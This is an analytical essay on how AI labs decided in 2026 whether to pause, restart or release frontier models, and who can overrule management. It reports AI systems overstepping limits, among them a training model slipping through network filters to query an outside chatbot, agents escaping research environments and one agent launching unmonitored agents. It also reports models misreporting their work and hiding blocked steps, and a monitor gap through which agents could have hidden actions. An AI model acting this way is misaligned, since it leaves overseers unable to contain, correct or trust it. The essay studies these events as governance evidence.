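Anthropic published its second Risk Report on 14 August 2026, covering the period to 15 July, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. The company raised its rating of the risk of catastrophe from misaligned models in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low". It also revealed a system called Model 2, which was somewhat more capable than Mythos 5, its best released model. It had no plans to release Model 2.

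Anthropic was less sure of its assessment of Model 2 than of those in earlier reports. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) quotes the company's explanation that its most concrete tests "no longer capture increases in models' capabilities". Other measures gave mixed results. The blogger thezvi, reviewing the document in *Anthropic Risk Report*, notes that Model 2 led by only 1.5 points on a general index of capability, equivalent to about a month of progress. But Anthropic's remaining promises to delay depend on how well models can substitute for its researchers, and on a test of that ability Model 2 scored 62.8 per cent, against 50.3 per cent for Mythos 5.

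The company also disclosed several mistakes. For eleven months, filters meant to block help with biological weapons did not run on traffic from some contractors. The gap covered about 50,000 people and 133 million exchanges. Training had repeatedly exposed models' written reasoning to the grading process, which can teach a model to hide its reasoning. An employee's agent had launched other agents without monitoring on a computer cluster with very sensitive resources. A filter meant to keep examples of deceptive AI behaviour out of training data had failed for several generations of models before anyone noticed.

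Anthropic had warned about such errors in a risk update on an earlier model, Mythos Preview. It wrote that mistakes in its training, monitoring, evaluation and security reflected a standard of rigour that "would be insufficient for more capable future models". Some of the failures in the new report predate the warning, so those don't show that the company ignored it. But Anthropic had more capable models by August, and no rule had required it to demonstrate better rigour before training them. A programme decision ought to depend on findings like the one in the risk update.

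In the report, Anthropic concluded that the benefits of its continued development outweighed the harms. It counted as benefits its safeguards, its research on making models behave well, its support for some safety laws and its openness about risk. It also acknowledged that its success speeds up AI development elsewhere, because competitors copy its models' outputs, use its products in their own research, learn from its methods and attract investment by pointing to its results. Anthropic rates the risk that remains after taking its safeguards into account, so the conclusion also depends on those safeguards working as described, which is a substantial assumption given the failures in the same document.

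The blogger thezvi is broadly grateful for the report but says Anthropic obviously cannot be objective about whether it should keep going. The report's scope is another weakness. Its misalignment analysis covers present models, including ways they might corrupt their successors, but doesn't estimate the risks of the models Anthropic plans to build next, which are the ones a decision to keep scaling is about.

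Anthropic announced no general slowdown with the report, but it stopped some work that summer at its own discretion. After three security incidents that it disclosed in July, it suspended outside cyber evaluations of unreleased models and, for several weeks, its riskier reinforcement learning environments, as Axios reported in *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026).

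### What OpenAI and Google DeepMind require

The main development rule in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework requires the company to halt further development of a model that reaches the Critical threshold until it has specified adequate safeguards. The rule is tied to Critical rather than the lower High threshold because a Critical model could do severe harm from inside the lab, while a High model mostly becomes dangerous when other people can use it. For AI research, a model reaches Critical when it can fully automate the work, for instance by producing a generation's worth of improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024.

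OpenAI first acted on the rule in August 2026, when it could not yet confirm that Astra was below Critical. Unlike most release procedures, the rule affected training. But it applies to a particular model, and work on that model can resume once OpenAI judges the safeguards sufficient. It does not determine whether OpenAI should start a larger run afterwards, how much computing power to use, or how long to wait. There is also no threshold above Critical, so a model far more capable than Astra would fall into the same category, and OpenAI would again have to decide what "sufficient" means.

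In November OpenAI wrote that it now used safety cases and demanded stronger evidence of aligned behaviour throughout training, and that this slowed its releases. Later that month its chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, proposed something closer to a rule for the programme. According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), developers would have to prove that they had adequate safeguards each time their models were about to pass a set capability limit. Altman and Brockman offered this as a shared industry standard but did not say who would enforce it.

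Google DeepMind included a possible halt in the first version of its Frontier Safety Framework, in May 2024. If a model reached the company's warning levels before protections were ready, the company would pause deployment or development, or take other measures to keep the model from becoming dangerous without protection. In February 2025 it added that whether it adopted the framework's measures might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones. Its September 2025 review of large-scale internal use covers how staff use an existing model and doesn't decide whether to train the next one. The review could still affect the speed of the programme, because a lab that can't use its best model for research will progress more slowly.

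### The decisions made in contracts

A lab largely decides whether to keep scaling when it buys computing power. Data centres take so long to build that a lab must commit to them before it can test the models it will train there. In October 2025 Anthropic announced a deal worth tens of billions of dollars for up to one million of Google's AI chips, with more than a gigawatt of capacity due in 2026. The following month OpenAI agreed to buy $38 billion of computing from Amazon over seven years. Executives sign such contracts, and in most large companies the board approves the biggest. The people who write safety reports usually have no formal role in these deals.

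Under Anthropic's policy, the Responsible Scaling Officer must review major contracts, such as partnerships to deploy models, for consistency with the policy. An order for chips could also qualify, but the officer would have little to check it against, since the policy sets no limit on how quickly Anthropic may expand its computing power.

None of these contracts forces a lab to train a stronger model. The lab can use the same chips to serve customers or do safety research, so a short pause costs less than it might appear. A hypothetical lab that pays $10 billion a year for computing power and leaves all of it idle for six weeks wastes about $1.15 billion. If it moves 85 per cent of the capacity to other work, roughly the share OpenAI managed in one week of August 2026, the waste falls to about $170 million. A pause of a year or more is harder to sustain, because the lab has to keep finding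 that much other work and its investors expect better models.

Anthropic now has public shareholders to satisfy. Its market value reached $2 trillion on its first day of trading in November 2026 and then settled around $1.3 trillion, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. Less than two weeks after the listing, the company still announced the delay to its next training run. It said it would use the six weeks to move technical staff to safety and security projects and to install systems that better protect its models' weights. Amodei called the company's delays costly and said this one was a precaution, not a response to any particular danger. Financial commitments therefore don't rule out a delay of weeks, but they are a much greater obstacle to a stop with no end date. By the time a lab considers such a stop, it may have signed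 contracts that it can pay for only if it keeps growing.

### Would stopping alone make anyone safer?

Anthropic's case against pausing alone has stayed much the same since February 2026. The Irish Times (2026) reported that in June the company said it would be good for the world to have the option of slowing or temporarily pausing frontier development, but that a slowdown by one lab could backfire if less cautious developers kept going. The company thought a meaningful pause would need several well-funded labs in several countries. Amodei also argues for being in front, because Anthropic tries to set standards that rivals feel pressure to match, and he believes this works best for the leading company. He admits that being ahead also speeds up the field.

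Critics answer that every lab can reason this way. Suppose three labs have models that could all help the same terrorists build the same weapon. The chance of a catastrophe (again using invented figures) is 8 per cent if one lab continues, 9.5 per cent if two do and 10 per cent if all three do. Each lab can truthfully say that stopping alone would cut the risk by only half a percentage point, so all three continue. Those three reductions add up to 1.5 points, but the risk would fall by 10 points if all three stopped, so the labs' separate calculations leave out most of the risk.

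The critics are right about the arithmetic, but this alone doesn't refute Anthropic, because a lab in the example that stops by itself achieves almost nothing. The example does show that marginal risk is the wrong measure for judging the industry, and a poor one for a lab deciding whether to support a joint limit.

The argument against stopping alone is much weaker for harms that begin inside a lab. If each of the three labs has a separate 3.5 per cent chance of losing control of its own internal model, with catastrophic results, the chance that at least one does is about 10 per cent. A lab that stops and secures its models cuts that to about 6.9 per cent. For the pause to do more harm than good, it would have to raise the risk at each of the other two labs from 3.5 to more than 5.2 per cent. That could happen if they relied heavily on the first lab's safety research or felt pressure from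 its example, but it is a lot to assume about a pause of a few months. A lab that cites its rivals should therefore say which kind of harm it means, because having similar products on the market does nothing to contain a model that escapes from the lab's own computers.

The argument is also weaker for the leading lab, which can't say as confidently as a lab in second place that a rival will build the dangerous model anyway. In August 2026 Anthropic had an unreleased model stronger than anything it sold, and one analyst told Axios that the company was essentially in the lead. Anthropic promises in its policy to delay when it is clearly ahead, but the promise takes effect only at the "highly capable" level. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi argues that by racing to stay in front, Anthropic induces others to race as well, and that on Amodei's own account a company can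 still raise standards from second place.

Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3.0, has defended the change. By Williams and Freund's account, he accepts that giving up the implied promise to pause was the biggest change in the policy. He stresses how much effort the ASL-3 protections took, says that the highest security standards are not currently achievable, and doesn't expect sufficient regulation. If he is right, the old policy would eventually have required Anthropic to stop for as long as those standards remained out of reach. Karnofsky sees that as a reason to change the rule, but someone more worried about the models could see it as a reason not to build them, since a lab that can't protect a model from theft by a hostile state is no safer for having dropped its promise to do so. The disagreement is over how much good Anthropic does by staying at the frontier, which is hard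 to measure and which the company has a strong incentive to overestimate.

Williams and Freund disliked the change at first but came to support it. They thought Anthropic could keep the promise and fall behind, keep it and use the exception, or drop it and explain why. They preferred the last option as more honest, because using the exception would have tempted the company to argue that its marginal risk was small even when it wasn't. They also doubted that Anthropic would ever have paused. But they saw a real loss in giving up the promise. A pause would have been a believable signal that the danger was serious, because it required a sacrifice, and it might have pushed governments to act. A report that calls the risk unacceptable while defending the next release won't have that effect.

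I find their preference for honesty partly persuasive, but it supports replacing a promise that isn't credible with a smaller, credible one, whereas Anthropic mostly replaced its promise with reporting.

Williams and Freund suggest promises that the company could keep no matter what its rivals did, such as minimum staffing for its safety goals or board approval before it deploys models above a certain capability.

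In 2026 OpenAI halted some of its training and Anthropic postponed a run, each without an agreement with the other. OpenAI says its pause set it back competitively, and that it acted without knowing whether other labs applied comparable standards. Neither company dropped out of the race. Delays of a few weeks are little evidence of what a year-long delay would do. But labs' fear of losing the lead in a long pause doesn't explain why they can't commit in advance to brief ones after a serious failure. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded the nonprofit Guidelight AI Standards, told Fortune (2026) that the field needs "predictable, verifiable pacing" in place of ad hoc decisions. Anthropic has accepted that the pace of research is a separate question from the safety of particular models, and plans to publish a policy framework on pace by 15 January 2027, according to EconoTimes'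 *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026).

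## OpenAI's pauses of 2026, decision by decision

Between July and November 2026, OpenAI paused much of its frontier training twice, held back its largest planned run, released two models in its Astra line and refused to release a third. These decisions came after the July break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Astra was not involved in the break-in.

*Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models*, which OpenAI published on 20 July 2026, describes a smaller restriction, on internal deployment. Staff had been trying out a model trained for long tasks, and it failed in ways that existing tests had not covered. The company suspended access, wrote new tests, added monitoring and then restored limited access.

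The table lists the decisions that followed, in the order the public learned of them. OpenAI has not publicly said who made any of them. Under its Preparedness Framework, the chief executive or a designee approves releases, so Sam Altman or his designee presumably approved the two Astra models. That inference is weaker for the training pauses, most of which fell outside the framework.

| Made public | Decision | Kind | Announced by | Written rule |
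|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 August | Stop Astra work that lacked stricter security | Development of one model | OpenAI post | Preparedness Framework, Critical threshold |
| 18 August | Pause reinforcement learning on the latest models for two weeks | Programme | OpenAI post and press briefing | None cited |
| 18 August | Keep the largest planned run on hold | Programme | OpenAI post and press briefing | None cited |
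| 1 September | Restart the large run (28 August) | Programme | OpenAI post | New security requirements |
| 1 September | Rate Astra Critical and find its safeguards sufficient for release | Release approval | OpenAI post | Preparedness Framework |
| Late September | Pause training of the most capable models | Programme | OpenAI incident report | Safety case for the affected run |
| 28 September | Withhold GPT-6.1 Astra | Release approval, refused | Saachi Jain, head of safety systems | An unpublished "bar" |
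| 23 October | Resume training (1 October) | Programme | OpenAI post | Conditions set in September |
| 17 November | Release GPT-6.2 Astra | Release approval | OpenAI announcement and system card | Preparedness Framework |

### The August slowdown

OpenAI concluded on the night of 6 August that it could not rule out Critical cyber ability in Astra, and announced this the next day. The company had also voluntarily told the White House that it planned to delay the release, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*.

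The finding led OpenAI to restrict Astra's development before anyone had to decide whether to release it. OpenAI stopped internal work with Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements and let the rest continue. Read literally, the Preparedness Framework requires OpenAI to go further and halt all further development of a Critical model until it has specified adequate safeguards. OpenAI could answer that it had not yet confirmed the rating, and that it specified new safeguards on the day it announced the finding. Those answers are reasonable, but accepting them means replacing the promised halt with a case-by-case review. On 18 August OpenAI was still holding back "a significant number" of Astra workloads while others ran.

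The company disclosed a broader slowdown that day. It had paused reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release for two weeks, and the pause had already ended. OpenAI's later account of its computing use suggests that the pause fell between 20 July, when the company temporarily shut down a computing service used for training, and 6 August. If so, the finding about Astra came too late to cause the pause, and the framework's rule on Critical models doesn't explain it. OpenAI cited no other rule, and said it now needed an approach that went beyond the framework.

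Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*, reported that OpenAI had never before paused part of its AI development over safety. Pachocki briefed reporters ahead of the announcement. Altman gave a reason on X, writing that the company had always said it would act if capabilities were outstripping safety and alignment. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) took this to suggest that Astra itself was showing signs of misalignment. Two weeks later, OpenAI called Astra its most aligned model to date.

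OpenAI justified resuming after the two weeks by describing the precautions it had taken. It had isolated risky computing jobs from one another and from the internet, attacked its own research systems to find weaknesses, and extended its monitoring. Engineers reviewed the jobs one by one to decide which could restart. The company published no results showing how well these precautions worked.

### What the monitoring costs

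Before the summer, OpenAI mainly monitored the work it considered riskiest. The new system covers all reinforcement learning and testing with tools for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier release. From 7 August it also covered every use of Astra with tools. Detectors inspect the model's internal activity as it produces each fragment of text, and pass anything suspicious to larger automated investigators. If these find a likely breach of a critical security boundary, they alert staff. OpenAI expects staff to pause the work unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

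OpenAI estimated that the monitoring uses roughly 20 per cent as much computing as the inference it monitors. Inference means running a model to produce output. Reinforcement learning uses a great deal of it because the model has to attempt many tasks.

The figure is a fifth of the computing used for the monitored inference, not of all OpenAI's computing. If monitored inference accounted for 40 per cent of a lab's total computing (an invented figure), monitoring would add 0.2 × 40 = 8 per cent of the total. Leaving every chip idle for two weeks would waste about 4 per cent of a year's computing, so in this example a year of monitoring uses roughly twice as much computing as the pause wastes. Monitoring also continues after training resumes, so a lab's willingness to keep doing it may be better evidence of restraint than a short stop.

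### The largest run restarts

When OpenAI announced the two-week pause, it was still holding back its largest planned reinforcement learning run. It said it would first use smaller runs and tests to study how its models behaved, check its safeguards and gather more evidence of alignment. Ten days later, on 28 August, it restarted that run.

OpenAI made this public on 1 September, in three sentences of a post about the coming release of Astra. It said that the larger runs were for future versions of Astra, and that it had restarted this one after putting new safety and security requirements in place. It was still holding back some smaller experimental runs. The post's many test results concern the Astra model that customers were about to receive. OpenAI did not say what the smaller runs had shown about the model it was now going to train, although in August it had cited that evidence as the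 reason for waiting.

This decision affected the capability of OpenAI's next models more directly than any other the company made that summer, but the public got much better evidence about the release than about this decision.

### Astra at Critical

In the same post, OpenAI confirmed that Astra had reached Critical in cybersecurity and declared its safeguards sufficient for release. Astra scored 100 per cent on ExploitBench, a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI worried that the model might have seen the answers in training, so it built a new test from 20 recently disclosed flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser. Astra again did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol, and it found and used two previously unknown flaws. In trials led by experts, it also broke out of a hardened browser and took full control of a hardened operating system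 from an ordinary user account.

OpenAI had to show that neither malicious users nor the model itself would use these abilities to cause harm. For malicious users, it reported that Astra refused 91.5 per cent of a set of requests meant to trick it into forbidden cyber work, up from 59 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. But if each attempt had an independent 8.5 per cent chance of success, an attacker who tried ten times would have an almost 60 per cent chance of succeeding at least once. OpenAI also added filters outside the model, restricted accounts it judged risky, and initially limited advanced cyber work to a small group of testers.

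To find out whether Astra would misbehave unprompted, OpenAI gave it very hard or impossible hacking tasks and placed decoys nearby, so that it could cheat by attacking the surrounding systems. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to attack the decoys in 56 per cent of tests when it ran without its usual safeguards, while Astra never did. The result is encouraging, but how much it proves depends on the number of tests. No attempts in 100 tests would still be compatible with a true rate of up to about 3 per cent, and many customers would be running the model at once.

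OpenAI released the model as GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, as Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reported. That was 27 days after the company announced it couldn't rule out the Critical rating.

### The pause that ended on 1 October

The new controls failed within weeks. On 20 September, a model in training that was not supposed to have live internet access found a gap in the network filters and used it to send questions to an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped that run, then paused all other training, testing and tool use involving its most capable models.

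Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) quotes the company's explanation. The safety case for the run had assumed that the model could not reach the live internet and that monitoring would detect any attempt that succeeded. The first assumption was false, so OpenAI could no longer rely on the safety case to justify continuing the run. This was the closest OpenAI came in 2026 to stopping training under a standard it had written beforehand.

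According to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026), the monitors detected the attempt and raised an alert within 15 minutes, and a person acknowledged it three minutes later. The run was then supposed to stop automatically but didn't, and staff were unsure whether it should have. It continued for about two and a half hours before someone stopped it by hand. If the alert had the highest priority, that was roughly five times as long as the August procedure allowed.

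OpenAI called the incident much less severe than some earlier ones, but took it seriously because it was the first since the company had strengthened its security. It decided to resume only after confirming that it had closed the gap and doing more red-teaming, meaning deliberate attacks on its own systems to find weaknesses. It also abandoned the model involved and planned a new training run with better alignment training.

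Training resumed on 1 October, and OpenAI announced this on 23 October in *Securing our frontier model training environment*. It described the pause as lasting 11 days, which counts from the incident. On the day of the incident, the company stopped only the affected run. It decided on the wider pause "subsequently", so the wider pause was probably shorter.

OpenAI gave more evidence for this restart than for the one in August. Teams of its AI agents had tried to escape from the research environments, and some succeeded. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes the company as saying that the agents found unknown software flaws and badly configured services, which let them move between systems and reach the live internet. OpenAI fixed these weaknesses, tightened its network restrictions, and then reported that it knew of no way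 to get online that agents could "trivially exploit" without the monitors noticing.

That careful statement does not rule out routes that take effort to exploit, or easy ones that the monitors would notice. In September the monitors did notice, and the run continued anyway, so the repaired shutdown system matters as much as the network controls. Exame (2026) notes that OpenAI's research systems still have the outside connections they need to operate, that the company concedes future models may find other gaps, and that OpenAI itself judged its protections sufficient.

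METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, reviewed part of the system in a pilot earlier in 2026 and published their findings on 22 October. Their review was not a condition of the restart. They found several weaknesses, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from the monitors, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). OpenAI told them it had since fixed all the weaknesses affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified this.

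### One Astra refused, the next approved

OpenAI kept releasing models while training of its strongest ones was paused. It released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna the week the pause began, as Israel National News reported in *OpenAI scraps new AI model release over safety standards*. On 28 September, with training still paused, Jain announced that the company would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which had been planned for October.

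GPT-6.1 Astra was better than its predecessor at finishing demanding work without help, but worse in two other ways. Reporter.gr's *Η OpenAI ακυρώνει την κυκλοφορία νέου μοντέλου τεχνητής νοημοσύνης λόγω ανησυχιών για την ασφάλεια* (2026), summarising Jain's interview with the Wall Street Journal, reported that the model was less honest with users about what it had and hadn't done. It also went ahead without asking permission, and sometimes tried to use outside tools and services when that might have been unsafe. Jain described a trade-off, since a model trained to stay within its limits may also give up too easily when it hits an obstacle.

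OpenAI withheld the model on safety grounds a day before its annual developer conference. But Jain's explanation, that the model "didn't quite meet the bar", refers to a standard that OpenAI has not published. The Preparedness Framework concentrates on severe harm, such as thousands of deaths, and nobody suggested that a model misreporting its work would cause harm on that scale. OpenAI evidently has a further standard for ordinary good behaviour, and applied it strictly here. At the conference it released GPT-6.1 Sol, a model of the same generation, according to Webtekno's *OpenAI, GPT-6.2 Astra ve GPT-6.2 Sol Modellerini ChatGPT ve Codex’e Getirdi*.

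GPT-6.2 Astra followed on 17 November, seven weeks after the refusal. OpenAI rated it Critical in cybersecurity and High in biology and chemistry. InfoCity's *OpenAI представила флагманские модели GPT-6.2 Astra и Sol* (2026) reported that it was also the company's first public model to rate High in AI self-improvement, the ability to speed up the development of new AI. In response, OpenAI tightened its filters and expanded its monitoring. OpenAI's evidence is in the *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), which covers the model's tests and safeguards and has a section on internal deployment.

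The card also has a section headed "Blocker Deception", on a problem similar to one that had stopped GPT-6.1 Astra. In *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, OpenAI acknowledged that in two tests the new models failed more often than GPT-6 Astra to mention obstacles that had blocked their work. On most other alignment tests they did about as well as GPT-6 Astra, and they took fewer improper actions in simulated office tasks. OpenAI may well have been right to approve the release, but it had refused GPT-6.1 Astra partly for reporting its work dishonestly, and the new models have a related fault. Without a published standard, nobody outside the company can check whether it treated the two cases alike.

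The High rating for self-improvement also raises the question of how much of its own research OpenAI should hand over to a system that speeds up the building of its successors. A release review is poorly suited to settling this, because filters and monitoring can limit what customers do with the model but not how much OpenAI relies on it.

### What OpenAI has not disclosed

The largest gap in the public record is that OpenAI has not said what its Safety Advisory Group recommended at any of these points, whether anyone objected, or whether the board's Safety and Security Committee examined a decision before it took effect. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether the advisers asked for longer pauses and were overruled, or whether the executives were more cautious than their advisers.

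OpenAI also hasn't explained why it chose two weeks for the first pause, or said how many runs the pause covered. It hasn't said whether its staff still use GPT-6.1 Astra. Jain described the problem in terms of what OpenAI ships to users, but a model that exceeds its permissions could do at least as much damage inside the company, where it may have access to research systems.

### Restraint or improvisation?

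These months can be read as evidence that self-restraint worked. OpenAI restricted Astra before it had confirmed the Critical rating, accepted a lasting overhead for monitoring, and delayed its largest run. It also seems to have learned. In July it stopped training only after a break-in at another company, but in September it did so after a few unauthorised questions to a chatbot. The second time, it also stopped more of its work, stated its conditions in advance and abandoned the model responsible. It disclosed embarrassing details too, such as the failed shutdown.

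Critics can reply that OpenAI made up the rules as it went along. No published rule required the first pause. OpenAI was still writing the security requirements for GPT-6.2 Astra while the model was on hold, and it published its account of the staged safety reviews on 18 November, the day after the model's release. Each time, OpenAI set the conditions for continuing and then judged whether it had met them. It announced both restarts only after they had happened, so nobody outside the company could object beforehand.

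Improvising isn't always a fault, since a framework drafted mostly in 2023 could not cover everything. In 2026 OpenAI mostly improvised toward caution, and its September pause went well beyond what the Preparedness Framework required.

The delays were also short, and their effect on the programme is uncertain, since OpenAI moved most of the computing power freed by the August restrictions to other models. The training pauses are better evidence of restraint than the decision to withhold GPT-6.1 Astra. Withholding Astra was partly in OpenAI's commercial interest, because customers also dislike a model that oversteps its instructions and misreports its work. The training pauses delayed future products without improving anything customers could already buy, though OpenAI had other reasons for them, including a Senate investigation into the Hugging Face breach.

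On balance, the events show that OpenAI's leaders were willing to accept delays of a few weeks when they were worried themselves. In no public case from these months did a rule, an adviser or the board stop executives who wanted to continue, so it is unclear whether anyone could have. For someone assigning the two mandates, the improvisation is therefore the more important finding. The next executives may be less worried, and they could loosen the rules OpenAI wrote for itself in 2026 as easily as their predecessors tightened them.

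## Who can overrule management: boards, trusts and safety committees

OpenAI has a committee of directors that can overrule its executives and halt a release. Anthropic has an outside trust that elects most of its board and must approve some of its Risk Reports. Neither company has published a rule that explicitly lets these bodies stop a training run. At Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI, a few founders have final authority over both releases and training runs.

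### OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee

OpenAI's board formed a safety committee in May 2024. At first it could only advise the full board, and Altman was one of the four directors who led it, according to OpenAI (2024). That September, Zico Kolter, head of the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University, became chair, and Altman was no longer listed as a member. OpenAI promised in *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024) that executives would brief the committee on safety tests before major releases. The committee, along with the full board, could delay a release until the company had addressed any safety concerns.

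The committee's present powers date from OpenAI's restructuring in October 2025. OpenAI was then a nonprofit that controlled a business. Its original plan, from December 2024, would have separated the two and left the nonprofit with charitable work that had no explicit connection to AI safety, according to Not For Private Gain, a coalition critical of the restructuring. The attorneys general of California and Delaware, who oversee charities, pressed OpenAI to keep the nonprofit in control. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, appoints and can remove the directors of the business, OpenAI Group. OpenAI Group is a public benefit corporation, a company that must consider interests beyond its shareholders'. The board of such a company normally decides how to weigh those interests, as The Conversation's *OpenAI has deleted the word 'safely' from its mission* explains.

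In return for not objecting, the attorneys general obtained written commitments, which appear in the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) and the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). Four of them bear on release and scaling:

- On safety and security issues, the company's directors may consider only OpenAI's mission, which is to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity. They may not consider shareholders' financial interests.
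- The committee belongs to the Foundation, oversees safety in "model development and deployment", and has a contractual "effective approval right" over the company's actions in that area.
- The committee can require safeguards, "up to and including halting the release of models or AI systems", even when OpenAI's own risk thresholds would permit release.
- The committee's chair may not be a director of the company, but can attend all its board meetings and receives everything its directors receive about safety.

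The mission-only rule is much stricter than the usual duty of a public benefit corporation. It applies to directors, but under the Preparedness Framework the chief executive or a designee approves releases. Altman is also a director, and it is unclear whether the rule binds him when he approves a model as chief executive.

Kolter testified about the committee's work in May 2026, in Elon Musk's lawsuit over OpenAI's change from a nonprofit, in which the jury sided with OpenAI (KTVU, *Live updates*, 2026). Not For Private Gain (2026) quotes the transcript: "there were two times where we sort of formally requested a delay of models". Kolter added that the committee had delayed models on many other occasions by asking for more information before the final review, and that it had met no pushback.

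This is the best public evidence that anyone outside OpenAI's management has changed a release. It weakens a criticism by Robert Weissman of the advocacy group Public Citizen, who called the nonprofit's control "illusory" when OpenAI restructured, saying there was no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2025). But the public doesn't know which models the committee delayed, for how long or why. The committee's requests also met no resistance, so they don't show what would happen if executives refused one.

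### Does the committee's power reach training?

There is a reasonable case that the committee can stop a training run, although Kolter described delays to models and the published agreements never mention training. The committee's remit includes model development, and starting a dangerous run is plausibly an action "relating to safety and security", which its approval right covers. It can also require "mitigation measures", and slowing development could be one. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who joined the committee in September 2026, uses the term that way in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (2026) when listing what AI developers can do to reduce risk. However, the statement is about developers in general, not the committee's powers.

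The wording of the halting power, however, suggests that it goes no further than halting a release, because "up to and including" normally introduces the most that someone can do. The approval right must also be "consistent with current practice" as it stood before the restructuring, and in 2024 OpenAI described that practice mainly in terms of launches.

OpenAI's safety committee can presumably question a training run, but it may not be able to stop one. Two unpublished documents could settle this. A September 2024 board resolution defines the committee's authority, and a contract creates the approval right. OpenAI had to give the contract to California's attorney general. Not For Private Gain has asked OpenAI to publish the resolution and the relevant language of the contract.

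OpenAI's safety committee might influence training by approving the rules for it, without voting on each run. In 2024 OpenAI said the committee would approve a new safety framework with criteria for launching models. OpenAI was still writing its rules for training runs in September 2026. If the committee must approve those too, it could set conditions for every run.

Its position is weakest on larger scaling decisions. Not For Private Gain points out that OpenAI has never publicly explained what it counts as a safety and security decision. If the company treats a chip order or the size of its next training run as a commercial matter, neither the mission-only rule nor the approval right applies.

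### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic describes its Long-Term Benefit Trust as an independent body of five trustees with experience in AI safety, national security, public policy and social enterprise. According to CNA's *Anthropic adds former Harvard science dean to oversight body*, the trustees include Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the US Federal Reserve, and the physicist Christopher Stubbs, who joined in October 2026.

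The Trust holds a special class of shares, Class T, which carries no right to profits but lets the trustees elect and remove a majority of the board's directors. The trustees can't dismiss the chief executive directly, as NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* notes in its account of Anthropic's stock market filing. They would have to persuade their directors to do so, or replace them with others who would. Anthropic's seven founders, voting together, control 50.1 per cent of the votes on most other shareholder matters, including the election of the remaining directors.

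KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* reported that the Trust's power makes Anthropic a "controlled company" under Nasdaq's rules, which exempts it from the requirement to have an independent nominating and governance committee. Anthropic has used the exemption to put Daniela Amodei, its president and the chief executive's sister, on that committee. The board also has a two-member safety and risk committee, but the approval powers in the scaling policy belong to the full board and the Trust.

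The board and the Trust must both approve any Risk Report that relies heavily on marginal risk, so either can reject the argument that Anthropic may as well continue because its rivals will build similar models anyway. But Anthropic doesn't specify who judges whether a report relies on marginal risk heavily enough to need their approval. If the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer do, they also decide whether the Trust gets a vote.

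Version 3.2 of the policy, from April 2026, gave the Trust more ways to check Anthropic's reasoning. The Trust can request an external review of all or part of a Risk Report, must approve the reviewers, and receives regular briefings on model training and test results. It can also trigger the compulsory review of a report on a "highly capable" model by finding that the public version leaves out important information, even if executives disagree.

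The trustees do not vote on individual releases or training runs, and Risk Reports are too infrequent to give them a say in each one. The board also only has to consult the Trust before changing the policy, so trustees who objected to losing their right of approval would have to resort to replacing directors.

### Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI

Google DeepMind belongs to Alphabet, whose founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, together hold a majority of the shareholder votes. Mark Zuckerberg holds a majority at Meta, where he is also chief executive and chair. These founders can choose the directors who would have to overrule management, and other shareholders can't outvote them. The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via 'Founder LLC'* notes that Meta resisted shareholder activists over children's safety for years before agreeing, in August 2026, to pay up to $18 billion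 to resolve the issue.

SpaceXAI is part of SpaceX, and The Straits Times reports that SpaceX's stock market listing concentrated power with Musk, its chief executive. Someone with that much control could stop a scaling programme in an afternoon, which no committee at OpenAI or Anthropic could do. But nobody else could stop it, and the next owner might want something different. Altman testified that OpenAI's founders once asked Musk what would happen to the company if he controlled it and then died. Musk said he might pass it on to his children (Gold and Delouya, 2026, *There was a ‘morale boost’ when Elon Musk left OpenAI*).

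| Who | Power over a release | Power over continued scaling |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee | Can delay or halt it | Oversees safety in development; power to stop training unclear |
| OpenAI Foundation's board | Can replace the company's directors | Can replace the company's directors |
| Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust | No vote on single releases; must approve a Risk Report that relies heavily on marginal risk | Same approval; can replace a majority of directors |
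| Anthropic's board | Same approval; can replace the chief executive | Same approval; approves changes to the scaling policy |
| Founders with voting control at Alphabet, Meta and SpaceX | Can replace the directors | Can replace the directors |

### November 2023: OpenAI's board dismisses Altman

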